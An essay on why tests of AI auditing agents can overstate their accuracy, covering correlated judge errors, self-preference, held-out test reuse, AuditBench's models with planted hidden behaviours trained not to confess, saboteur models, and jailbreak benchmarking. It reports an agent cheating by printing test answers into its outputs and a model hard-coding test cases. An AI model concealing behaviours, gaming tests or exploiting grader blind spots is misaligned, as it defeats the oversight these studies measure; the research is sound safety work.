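A false conclusion can get a high mark even when the auditor checks it on ordinary photographs and the researchers grade it on new ones. Suppose a bench detector responds to the colour brown, but the auditor concludes that it responds to wood. The photographs include many brown metal benches, which should refute the conclusion. But a vision-language model sorts the photographs into "wooden" and "not wooden", and it often labels brown metal as wood. Most of the brown metal benches end up in the wooden group, where the detector's high scores for them support the conclusion. The researchers use the same model to sort the new photographs, and it makes the same mistake.

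The problem is that the check and the grade share a component that makes errors. The refuting cases were present both times, and luck played no part in either score. In other audits, the shared component could be an image generator, a judge, or the language model that writes the prompts. According to the main text of the SAIA paper, the agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another instance of the same model writes the prompts for its check. If Claude overlooks a possibility when it forms a hypothesis, it may also overlook it when it writes the test.

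### How much a second check adds

Suppose the auditor's check and the researchers' grade each pass 20% of wrong conclusions. If their errors are independent, 4% of wrong conclusions pass both (0.2 × 0.2). That rises to 20% if their errors always coincide, because the grade then catches none of the wrong conclusions that the check missed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the cases in between. If each check misses an error with probability *p*, and the misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is

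*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

An auditor with a stopping rule normally reports only conclusions that have passed its own check. The table therefore shows how often the grader also passes a wrong conclusion that has passed that check, for *p* = 0.2. The last column assumes that half of the conclusions are wrong before any check and that correct ones always pass.

| Correlation | Both pass a wrong conclusion | Grade passes a wrong conclusion that passed the check | Share of conclusions passing both that are wrong |
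|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 52% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 16.7% |

Adding checks helps less when they share a component. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which a shared component sometimes makes every check fail together, and otherwise the checks fail independently. Suppose the shared component hides 10% of wrong conclusions from every check, and each check also misses 11% of the rest, so each misses about 20% in total. Two checks would then both pass about 11% of wrong conclusions, and ten would all pass about 10%, which is the lowest rate that any number of checks using the same component could reach.

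Separate components don't guarantee independent errors, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared 27 versions of a program that people had written independently from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

### An image generator that shares the detector's bias

Li and colleagues varied how often SAIA's image prompts for the tie detector specified men, changing "a person" to "a man" in 0 to 100% of them and to "a woman" in the rest. The agent found the detector's reliance on men every time, but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men.

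A likely reason is that a generator with the same bias as the detector hides the evidence of that bias. If the generator draws only men in ties, they all get high scores whatever else the agent changes, so nothing suggests that gender matters. Women in ties would get low scores, which would look odd beside the high-scoring photographs if the generator drew only women. The unaltered generator already tended to draw men in ties, which is close to the worst case, and Li and colleagues give this as one reason for including detectors that reverse a stereotype.

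The result is reassuring, but Li and colleagues altered only the words "a person", so SAIA could still get a picture of a woman by asking for one. A generator that drew a man anyway would be harder to work around. The experiment also used only one detector. It measured whether the agent found the right answer, not how often a wrong answer would pass both the check and the grade.

### Judges that favour their own answers

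Many audits end with a language model grading a written conclusion. If the same model wrote the conclusion, it may grade too generously, a tendency called self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024), an early study of self-preference, linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

Clear grading criteria don't remove self-preference bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether code would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual results. Eight of the models wrongly passed their own failing code significantly more often than failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 did so 20 times as often, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. Results on medical answers were more mixed.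 GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points, while two Llama models were less lenient towards their own answers than towards those of other developers' models.

A judge's preference for its own answers can extend to answers from other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of older open-weight models, and no judge saw its own answers. They held the answers fixed and changed the judge, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others makes the judge look biased when its family simply writes better answers. On average, a judge from the same family as the model that wrote an answer gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Adjusting for how predictable each judge found the text reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much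 of it. That would fit the finding in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) that hiding the models' names makes little difference.

In safety and agent evaluations, this favouritism often seems small. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign of it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), including models' judgements of themselves would have changed 6 of 318 classifications and none of the rankings. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), two of 14 comparisons showed significant favouritism and one showed the opposite.

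Self-preference probably doesn't explain SAIA's lead over the MAIA-style agents when GPT-4 compared their descriptions with the truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets of descriptions, so any bias toward its style would have helped both equally.

Some interpretability researchers use the same model to write explanations and score them. *DECODE* (2026) acknowledges the risk but argues that its scoring tasks reduce it, because the scorer has to classify text examples instead of giving an opinion on quality. Pombal and colleagues' results show that asking a factual question isn't enough protection by itself. DECODE's better safeguard is that it compares the classifications with what the network actually did, so the scorer can't raise the score just by liking the explanation. But a vague explanation might still score well if the model is unusually good at guessing what it meant when it wrote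 the explanation.

### How much another developer's judge helps

Choosing a judge from another family avoids favouritism towards the auditor's own family, but does much less about errors that most models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with 33% for random choices. After adjusting for factors such as accuracy, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points on that dataset and 7 on another. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will tend to accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself.

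Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that nine judges without an answer key gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a more capable judge may not be more independent.

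In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

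*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for judges of product labels, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The table shows the results of applying Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula to the correlations from both studies, again for two checks that each pass 20% of wrong conclusions.

| Source of the correlation | Two judges from | Correlation | Both pass a wrong conclusion |
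|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | The same developer | 0.44 | 11.0% |
| Kohli | Different developers | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| *SynthAVE* | The same model family | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| *SynthAVE* | Different model families | 0.34 | 9.4% |

Nobody measured these correlations on audits, so the last column is only an illustration. It suggests that using a grader from a different developer lowers the risk by one to three percentage points, which still leaves it well above the 4% expected if the checks were independent. Using a different model, whoever developed it, may matter more, because a judge that gets the same question twice will usually repeat its mistake, which puts the risk close to 20%.

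A different type of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They gave the cases that each decision model had most confidently got wrong to language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The language models repeated 96% of one decision model's errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about half. Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion, since human raters had often disagreed about these cases.

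Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), models from three developers judged whether an automated auditor's findings matched defects that experts had reported. Each pair of models agreed on 79% to 88% of cases, so the result doesn't depend heavily on one model. The researchers also checked by hand every exact match behind the headline result and found no mistakes, which is better evidence that the matches were correct.

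*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) separated the roles more carefully. Claude Opus 5 wrote tests for language-model judges, GPT-5.2 decided which tests were valid, and neither was among the 11 judges ranked. The ranking largely agreed with one based on human labels (rank correlation 0.85). But all three votes on each test's validity came from GPT-5.2, and Ludwick and Hsiao say human annotation would give an independent estimate of the model's errors.

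### Does a human reviewer break the circle?

People also share errors, but apparently fewer than language models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander count a person who repeats an AI system's check as sharing none of its components, though the same cases may still be difficult for both. In practice, a reviewer may just read the auditor's conclusion and approve or reject it.

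In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people evaluate an answer they have already seen. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants, who knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, stated their confidence, read its answer, and stated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final judgement.

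After the research, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose on average, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers, so they had learned something. But their final accuracy was 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

A second group also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up and did no better, with an accuracy of 73%. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, this guidance came from the same model that had made the mistakes, and experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for GPT-4's answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

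Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. But every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged the same evidence without it. Trusting a source that is usually right is also reasonable when the evidence is hard to understand. Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and reveal little about the wider prospects for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They add that the bias may be weaker with expert reviewers or easier questions. A researcher reviewing a bench detector has an easier task than a layperson checking a claim about surgery, and can run the detector on more pictures.

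Human approval can inflate a model's grade. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. When the researchers graded the model against these labels instead of ones from unaided people, its F1-score was up to 0.56 higher for some labels.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoids this by showing annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgements. A reviewer of the bench audit could likewise sort the photographs by material before seeing the auditor's conclusion or the vision-language model's labels. The reviewer would probably recognise most of the brown metal benches as metal, and those benches' high scores would then count against the conclusion that the detector responds to wood.

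## What makes a test of an auditor independent

If a reviewer sorts photographs before reading the auditor's conclusion, the labels can't depend on that conclusion. Other parts of the test still might, for example if the researchers used the conclusion to choose the photographs. A *held-out test* is one whose inputs and results played no part in forming or selecting the conclusion, or in the decision to stop there. The conclusion may still have shaped the inputs, as it does when a generator draws new pictures of wooden benches to test a hypothesis about wooden benches. Held-out tests therefore vary a lot in how independent they are.

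### Where the held-out cases come from

The easiest option is to test the auditor on new draws from the generator it used. This rules out a good result due to lucky draws, but it doesn't catch errors that both tests share or supply refuting cases that the generator doesn't produce.

Testing on images from a different generator sometimes gives a more accurate score. Suppose the first generator puts 5% of its non-wooden benches on a beach and the second puts 20% there. The "wooden benches" hypothesis, which is right about 75% of the reference images, would score 0.975 on the first generator's images and 0.90 on the second's. The second score is still too high, but researchers can tell from the drop that the hypothesis is incomplete. If both generators put a blackboard in every classroom, though, the classroom hypothesis will get a perfect score on both sets of images.

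Natural data can solve this problem if they were chosen without using the hypothesis. If the data are a fair sample of the reference distribution, cases that refute the hypothesis appear as often as they do in reality, and the score estimates the accuracy the researchers want to know. Li and colleagues checked SAIA's conclusions on real photographs, but these don't fully qualify because the conclusions determined which groups were compared. Natural data also don't remove shared labelling errors, such as mistaking brown metal for wood.

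With planted ground truth, a grader can compare the auditor's report with the known answer without using any test inputs. A shared mistake can then affect the grade only through the comparison, for example if a judge treats "park benches" and "wooden benches" as equivalent. But this tests the auditor, and it provides little evidence about any one conclusion the auditor reaches about a real model. If an auditor is right about 60% of planted models, we can be 60% confident in its next report only if the next model resembles the planted ones.

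| Source of the test | Includes refuting cases | Removes luck | Removes shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws from the same generator | No more than before | Yes | No |
| A different generator | Sometimes more | Yes | Only those of the first generator |
| Natural data chosen without the hypothesis | At their natural rate | Yes, if the data are new | Those of the generator, but not of the labeller |
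| Planted ground truth | Doesn't need them | Yes, with enough new models | All except the judge's |

Researchers can also use several kinds of test in sequence. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested agents' alignment methods on the benchmarks the agents had optimised for, then on withheld benchmarks, and then with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations.

### When both halves come from one source

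Many researchers make a held-out test by splitting one set of tests in two. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a coding agent that designs statistical models. The agent isn't an auditor, but it searches in a similar loop, changing a model, looking at the scores and trying again.

The researchers wanted to find statistical models that predict well and print a description from which a language model can work out their predictions. In one test, they generate data from the rule *y* = 3*x*₀ + 2*x*₁ plus noise. The statistical model fits these data and prints an equation such as *y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁. GPT-4o is given only the printout and must work out what the model predicts when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. A statistical model's interpretability score is the share of such tests that GPT-4o passes.

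The agent could use 43 of the 200 tests during its search, and the other 157 were held out. The paper describes the split as random, but it doesn't appear to be, because the held-out set has 26 or 27 tests in each of six categories, while the development set has 17 in one category and only two in each of two others. The appendix also calls the 157 tests "new", so the researchers may have written them separately.

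Some models, most noticeably those designed by OpenAI's Codex at its highest effort setting, scored much better on the development tests than on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that many cheated by printing the answers to the development tests in their descriptions, although the instructions told the agent not to. Among the remaining models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65. Part of that agreement comes from the exclusion itself, since removing the models whose scores dropped most makes the rest look more consistent.

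A split like this can catch memorised answers, but not a weakness in the type of test both halves use. One of the best designs, HingeEBM, prints a simplified linear equation but predicts with a more precise formula. Some of the tests use curved functions, so a bad simplification would lose marks there. But all 200 tests use made-up data, and none checks whether the printout matches the model's predictions on a real dataset. If the simplification is more misleading on real data, neither half will show it.

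Singh and colleagues also ran tests that shared less with the search. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores correlated with the original ones at 0.83 and 0.85. The comparison showed that GPT-4o had sometimes guessed right when the printout didn't contain the answer. They also ranked the models' predictions on 16 new datasets, and these ranks correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78. They then gave the new designs to data-analysis agents and compared the agents' work on 13 datasets with analyses by human experts. Scores improved by 8% to 73%, depending on the agent. This last test is the most independent of the search, though GPT-4o was again the judge.

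In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tested a score for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for use in healthcare or finance. The score combines ratings of the agent's behaviour, the quality of its instructions and tools, the evidence that it complies with regulations, and the organisation's control over it. The program ProofAgent Harness created two packs of traps for each agent. It calculated the readiness score from a development pack of 25 turns of conversation, then used an exam pack of 10 turns with different traps to decide whether the agent passed or failed.

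Bousetouane tried this on 12 agents, each a different combination of model, instructions and industry, and four passed while eight failed. In 31 of the 32 pairs of a passing and a failing agent, the passing agent had the higher readiness score, and the other pair tied, for an AUC of 0.98. Bousetouane, who works at ProofAgent.ai, writes that using separate packs "prevents direct circular validation".

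Using a separate pack of traps for the exam prevents an agent from getting credit twice for the same traps. But the same program created both packs, and the same language models scored them. If those models overlook a certain kind of privacy breach, an agent that commits it will get a higher readiness score and also pass the exam.

The individual scores in the paper show how close the two packs are. The behaviour score was at most 52 for the agents that failed the exam and at least 96 for those that passed, so it predicts the result perfectly by itself. (The paper gives its AUC as 0.80, but the listed scores give 1.) It is also the score most like the exam, because it uses the same kind of trap and the same scorer. The other three scores can't improve on a perfect prediction, so these 12 cases provide no evidence that they help.

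The cases were also easy to tell apart. All six agents with poor instructions failed, as did the two without poor instructions that used the weakest model. The other four passed. Anyone who knew only the model and the quality of the instructions could have predicted every result. A harder test would use agents that differ less, with traps written and scored by people outside the company.

### How a held-out set wears out

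A held-out set loses its independence if people keep consulting it. Each score reveals something about those particular cases, which can shape the next hypothesis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists "checking a stopping condition" among the ways this happens.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 held-out photographs and submits 1,000 hypotheses that are no better than random guesses. The luckiest hypothesis will be correct on about 55% of the photographs. The auditor can score much higher by reversing every hypothesis that scored below 50%, then letting all 1,000 vote on each photograph. The majority vote will be correct on about 79% of the held-out photographs but only about 50% of new ones. This happens because each hypothesis has a small advantage on the held-out photographs by chance, and the vote combines these advantages.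 An agent could do something similar by accident if it kept adding details to its hypothesis whenever they raised the score.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives general formulas for the possible error when someone tests *k* models on *n* cases. If the models don't depend on earlier results, the error is on the order of

√(log *k* / *n*)

If they do, it can be as large as

√(*k* / *n*)

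With 1,000 of each, the formulas give 0.08 and 1. These are rough sizes, but they show how much worse things can get when each attempt builds on the results of the last.

Dwork and colleagues designed a *reusable holdout* to limit this damage. An analyst can do anything with the training set but can consult the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a function that gives each case a value between 0 and 1. For an auditor, the value could be 1 if the hypothesis is right about a photograph and 0 if it is wrong, so the average is the hypothesis's accuracy.

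Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If the two are close, Thresholdout only confirms that they are, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they are far apart, the hypothesis has overfitted the training set, and Thresholdout returns the held-out average with some random noise added. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method of ensuring that an answer depends very little on any one case. The analyst can't tell which held-out cases favour a hypothesis, and so can't tailor the next hypothesis to them.

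Dwork and colleagues prove that, with *n* cases drawn independently from one distribution, Thresholdout can reliably answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, provided the analyst's hypotheses don't overfit too often. The number of times they may overfit grows with *n*².

A second algorithm, SparseValidate, limits how much the analyst can learn. In its simplest use, it reports only whether a score reached a certain level. Suppose an auditor tries up to ten hypotheses on the same 20 held-out photographs, and stops once a hypothesis is right about at least 15. If the auditor hears only "pass" or "fail", then all earlier attempts must have failed whenever it makes a new one, so the ten hypotheses might as well have been fixed in advance. A worthless hypothesis has a 2.1% chance of passing, so the chance that any of ten worthless ones passes is at most 21%.

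If the auditor also sees the scores, it can learn from each failure which of the 15 possible scores, from 0 to 14, it got. It could then have any of more than 38 billion histories before the tenth attempt and choose a different hypothesis for each, so the same argument no longer gives a useful limit. SAIA sees every picture and its score after a failed check, so those pictures can't then serve as a held-out test.

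Neither algorithm would make SAIA's check independent. Both require a fixed set of held-out cases, whereas SAIA generates new pictures for each conclusion. Their guarantees apply only to the distribution the cases came from, so they can't detect that a generator never draws a classroom without a blackboard. They also need a reasonably large set. With 20 photographs, each one changes the score by five percentage points, and the noise needed to hide that change would make the answer nearly useless. An auditor that can keep sampling new cases could use e-values instead.

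### Little overfitting on Kaggle

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, says that researchers should ideally keep a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations. If the error from this reuse were usually as large as √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of evaluations and *n* is the number of test examples, many published scores would be meaningless.

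*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but Kaggle chooses the winner using only the private scores, which it reveals at the end. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

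Public and private scores were usually very close. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. One competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases, for which the two formulas give 0.006 and 0.38. Its public and private scores were almost the same, far from the worst case of 0.38. Gaps between the two scores were more common than chance alone would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions, but with such large test sets even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

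*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers the explanation that models tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand similar models get fewer chances to be lucky than a thousand unrelated ones. Later work has mostly supported the reassuring result. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors' surprise at it, and at a similar finding that models kept nearly the same ranking on a new version of the image benchmark ImageNet. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such problem in about 60% of automated searches for good training settings, and at least some in the other 40%.

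The Kaggle results are less reassuring for an auditor. Two of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found had very little test data, one with a public test set of 90 cases and the other with about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Many audits use even fewer cases. Kaggle's contestants also never saw the test answers, whereas the agent in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* could read its development tests and sometimes copied the answers.

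The comparison also can't detect wrong labels or unrepresentative data, because Kaggle shuffles the cases before dividing them and such problems would affect both parts equally. Roelofs and colleagues studied only overfitting from test set reuse and left out changes in the data. Their results are good evidence that a large held-out set can be used heavily without much overfitting, but they don't show that the set was a good test to begin with.

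### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic described three auditing agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* and tested them on models with planted behaviours.

The first investigating agent could chat with a model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. Anthropic gave it a model with a hidden goal that the model had learned to keep secret. Three of four human teams had found the goal in an earlier version of this exercise. The agent found it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. This suggests that some failures came from a bad start that other copies avoided.

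Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had specified, such as flattery. Anthropic then ran each test on models with and without the behaviour, and 88% of the tests distinguished the two groups. This standard is demanding because a test that flags every model fails it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The remaining agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that were only potentially concerning, which a person had to review. The agent therefore found the seven with a person's help in recognising them.

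All these figures come from comparisons with a known answer, so an agent couldn't do well by writing a test that agreed with its own mistake. But Anthropic acknowledges a different weakness in the investigator's result. It had used the same hidden-goal model to develop the agent, so some of the agent's tools and instructions may suit that model unusually well. Like any held-out test, a test with a planted answer can become less reliable as developers reuse it, and this happens quickly when there is only one model.

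### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provided many more by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, another quietly favours Russia's interests, and another invents citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour once by training on conversations that demonstrated it and once by training on documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, once with each of two methods, which produced 56 models in total.

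The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if a language-model judge found the true behaviour among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

| Configuration | Success rate |
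|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with contexts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reading the results of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools all used a second model to write varied inputs. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

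Sheshadri and colleagues call it a *tool-to-agent gap* when a tool reveals the right evidence but doesn't improve the audit. To measure what the tools revealed, they ran each one without the agent. In one version of this test, they told a judge what the planted behaviour was and asked whether each of the tool's outputs was strong evidence of it. This is much easier than an audit because the judge knows what to look for.

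One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. A tool that labels patterns in the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. Anyone who already knew about the cheating would have recognised this as a good clue, but the agents responded by asking ordinary coding questions. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

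Extra evidence can make an audit worse. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that other agents rarely considered. Researchers who tested the tools only when they already knew the answer would have missed this. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that such tests "may be misleading" about how useful a tool is in practice.

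The benchmark does not fully separate development from testing. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the overall success rates seem to include those 12. One of their two showcase examples also uses a tuning model, which argues against AI regulation. On that model, the tool that labels internal activity raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The other example is more convincing because it uses two models that played no part in tuning. Simulated user messages let the agent discover the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff in 15 of 16 runs on one and 14 of 16 on the other.

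The scoring is also generous, since an agent can name one true behaviour and nine false ones and still get full credit. Every model in the benchmark has something planted in it, so an agent loses no points by suspecting every model.

A smaller test by Anthropic included harmless models for this reason. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The sabotaging models weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so the result applies to a kind of sabotage that is easy to detect.

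### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find in some respects. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal workings that researchers can often interpret. A behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. Narrow training can also leave clues in what the model writes. The model that favoured Anthropic's staff had been trained on thousands of conversations demonstrating that behaviour, and the agent discovered it because the model, when asked to write a user's message, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. A natural bias might not come from such a concentrated set of examples.

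The AuditBench models were trained to hide their behaviours, whereas many natural flaws are in plain view. Before this training, about half of the answers from models trained on documents contained a confession when researchers tried to draw the behaviour out. Afterwards, the share was as low as 2%.

The success rate depends heavily on how the behaviours were planted, and this is the strongest reason for caution. Averaged over the tools, agents found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest group learned the behaviours from documents, while the hardest learned them from conversations and was trained not to confess by a stronger method. Nobody knows which group a natural behaviour would resemble, so neither percentage can be used to estimate the success rate of a real audit.

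Comparisons between tools are less fragile, but they can also change depending on which models are tested. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. The researchers had tuned the tools only on models with the weaker training, so the difference may partly reflect overfitting. The other models may also just be harder.

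Anthropic's agents noticed several behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. These discoveries are some evidence that auditors can find natural behaviours as well as artificial ones, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody has a list of the behaviours the agents missed.

### Published answers and a score without them

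Published findings by human experts avoid the artificiality of planted behaviours. The six studies that Haklay and colleagues used as an answer key describe *circuits*, groups of components that a language model uses for a particular task. In one task, the model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Other tasks include completing acronyms and tracking which object is in which box. The components are mostly attention heads, which copy information from one part of a text to another.

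The agent described what each component did, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the experts' descriptions. Some tasks had few expert descriptions to choose from. One had only two, so random matching would be right about half the time.

The answer key also wasn't independent of the agent. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could give the exact position and function of the components in the Mary and John circuit without running any experiments. GPT-5 showed signs of having memorized the published study of the circuit too. If an agent and a judge were both trained on the published answer, they may agree on it even where it is wrong.

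This kind of memorisation is hard to notice. The agent never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the published terms, and still made mistakes. To see whether it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so the agent was using the evidence. With less shuffling, its accuracy hardly changed. It may have recovered the real pattern from the noise or remembered the answer.

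Comparing the agent's explanations with the experts' also couldn't show why the agent did no better than a language model that wrote its explanations in one pass. The agent designed new experiments to see whether its hypotheses held more generally, but it earned no credit for this under the answer key. Its extra work may have been useless, or it may have improved the explanations in ways that the experts' descriptions were too rough to show.

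Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs neither experts nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. The researchers exchange two parts of each pair of heads separately, the part that decides where to look and the part that decides what to copy. They define the distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ as

½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

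where JSD measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change, KQ stands for exchanging the "where" part, and OV for exchanging the "what" part. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The *silhouette score* measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07. On four of the five tasks tested, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts', but on the other task there was almost no relationship (rank correlation 0.03).

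The distances come from the model itself, so memorised answers and lenient judges can't affect them. But the score covers only the grouping, so an agent that groups the right heads but describes their function wrongly scores the same as one that describes it correctly.

Haklay and colleagues also suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, which would make the score a less independent test. On the acronym task, the agent's 15 groupings averaged −0.02, while the best scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. A researcher who chose that grouping and reported 0.30 would be grading it with the same score used to select it. Some of its advantage might disappear if the researcher measured the distances again on new examples. Even if it didn't, 0.30 would be the result of the best of 15 attempts and a poor estimate of how the next one would score. Haklay and colleagues avoid this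 mistake by reporting the average alongside the best. Researchers could still use the score to choose a run if they then graded that run another way, such as by testing whether its descriptions predict what each head does on new text.

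## Automated red-teaming when one judge guides the search and counts the successes

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. An automated red-teamer does this in a loop much like an auditor's. It proposes an input, the subject model replies, and a judge scores how harmful the reply is. If the score is below a threshold, the red-teamer uses that score to choose the next input. Once a reply passes the threshold, or the attempts run out, it moves on to the next case. Researchers then report the *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which some reply passed.

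The judge's score can serve as the reward for the search, the rule for stopping it, and the metric for counting successes. If the judge then mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, the search stops and the reply counts as a success.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight ways of producing *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. In one method, PAIR, the language model Qwen3-30B both scored each round of the search and graded the final results. This overlap didn't obviously help PAIR, which succeeded in 21% of cases according to Qwen3-30B and 46% according to a separately trained classifier. Another method, for which Qwen3-30B had written the inputs, succeeded in 53% of cases according to Qwen3-30B but only 7% according to the classifier. The two graders also differ in what they count as success,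 so we can't tell from these figures how much the overlap mattered. Nguyen and colleagues disclose the overlap and recommend a separate final grader where possible.

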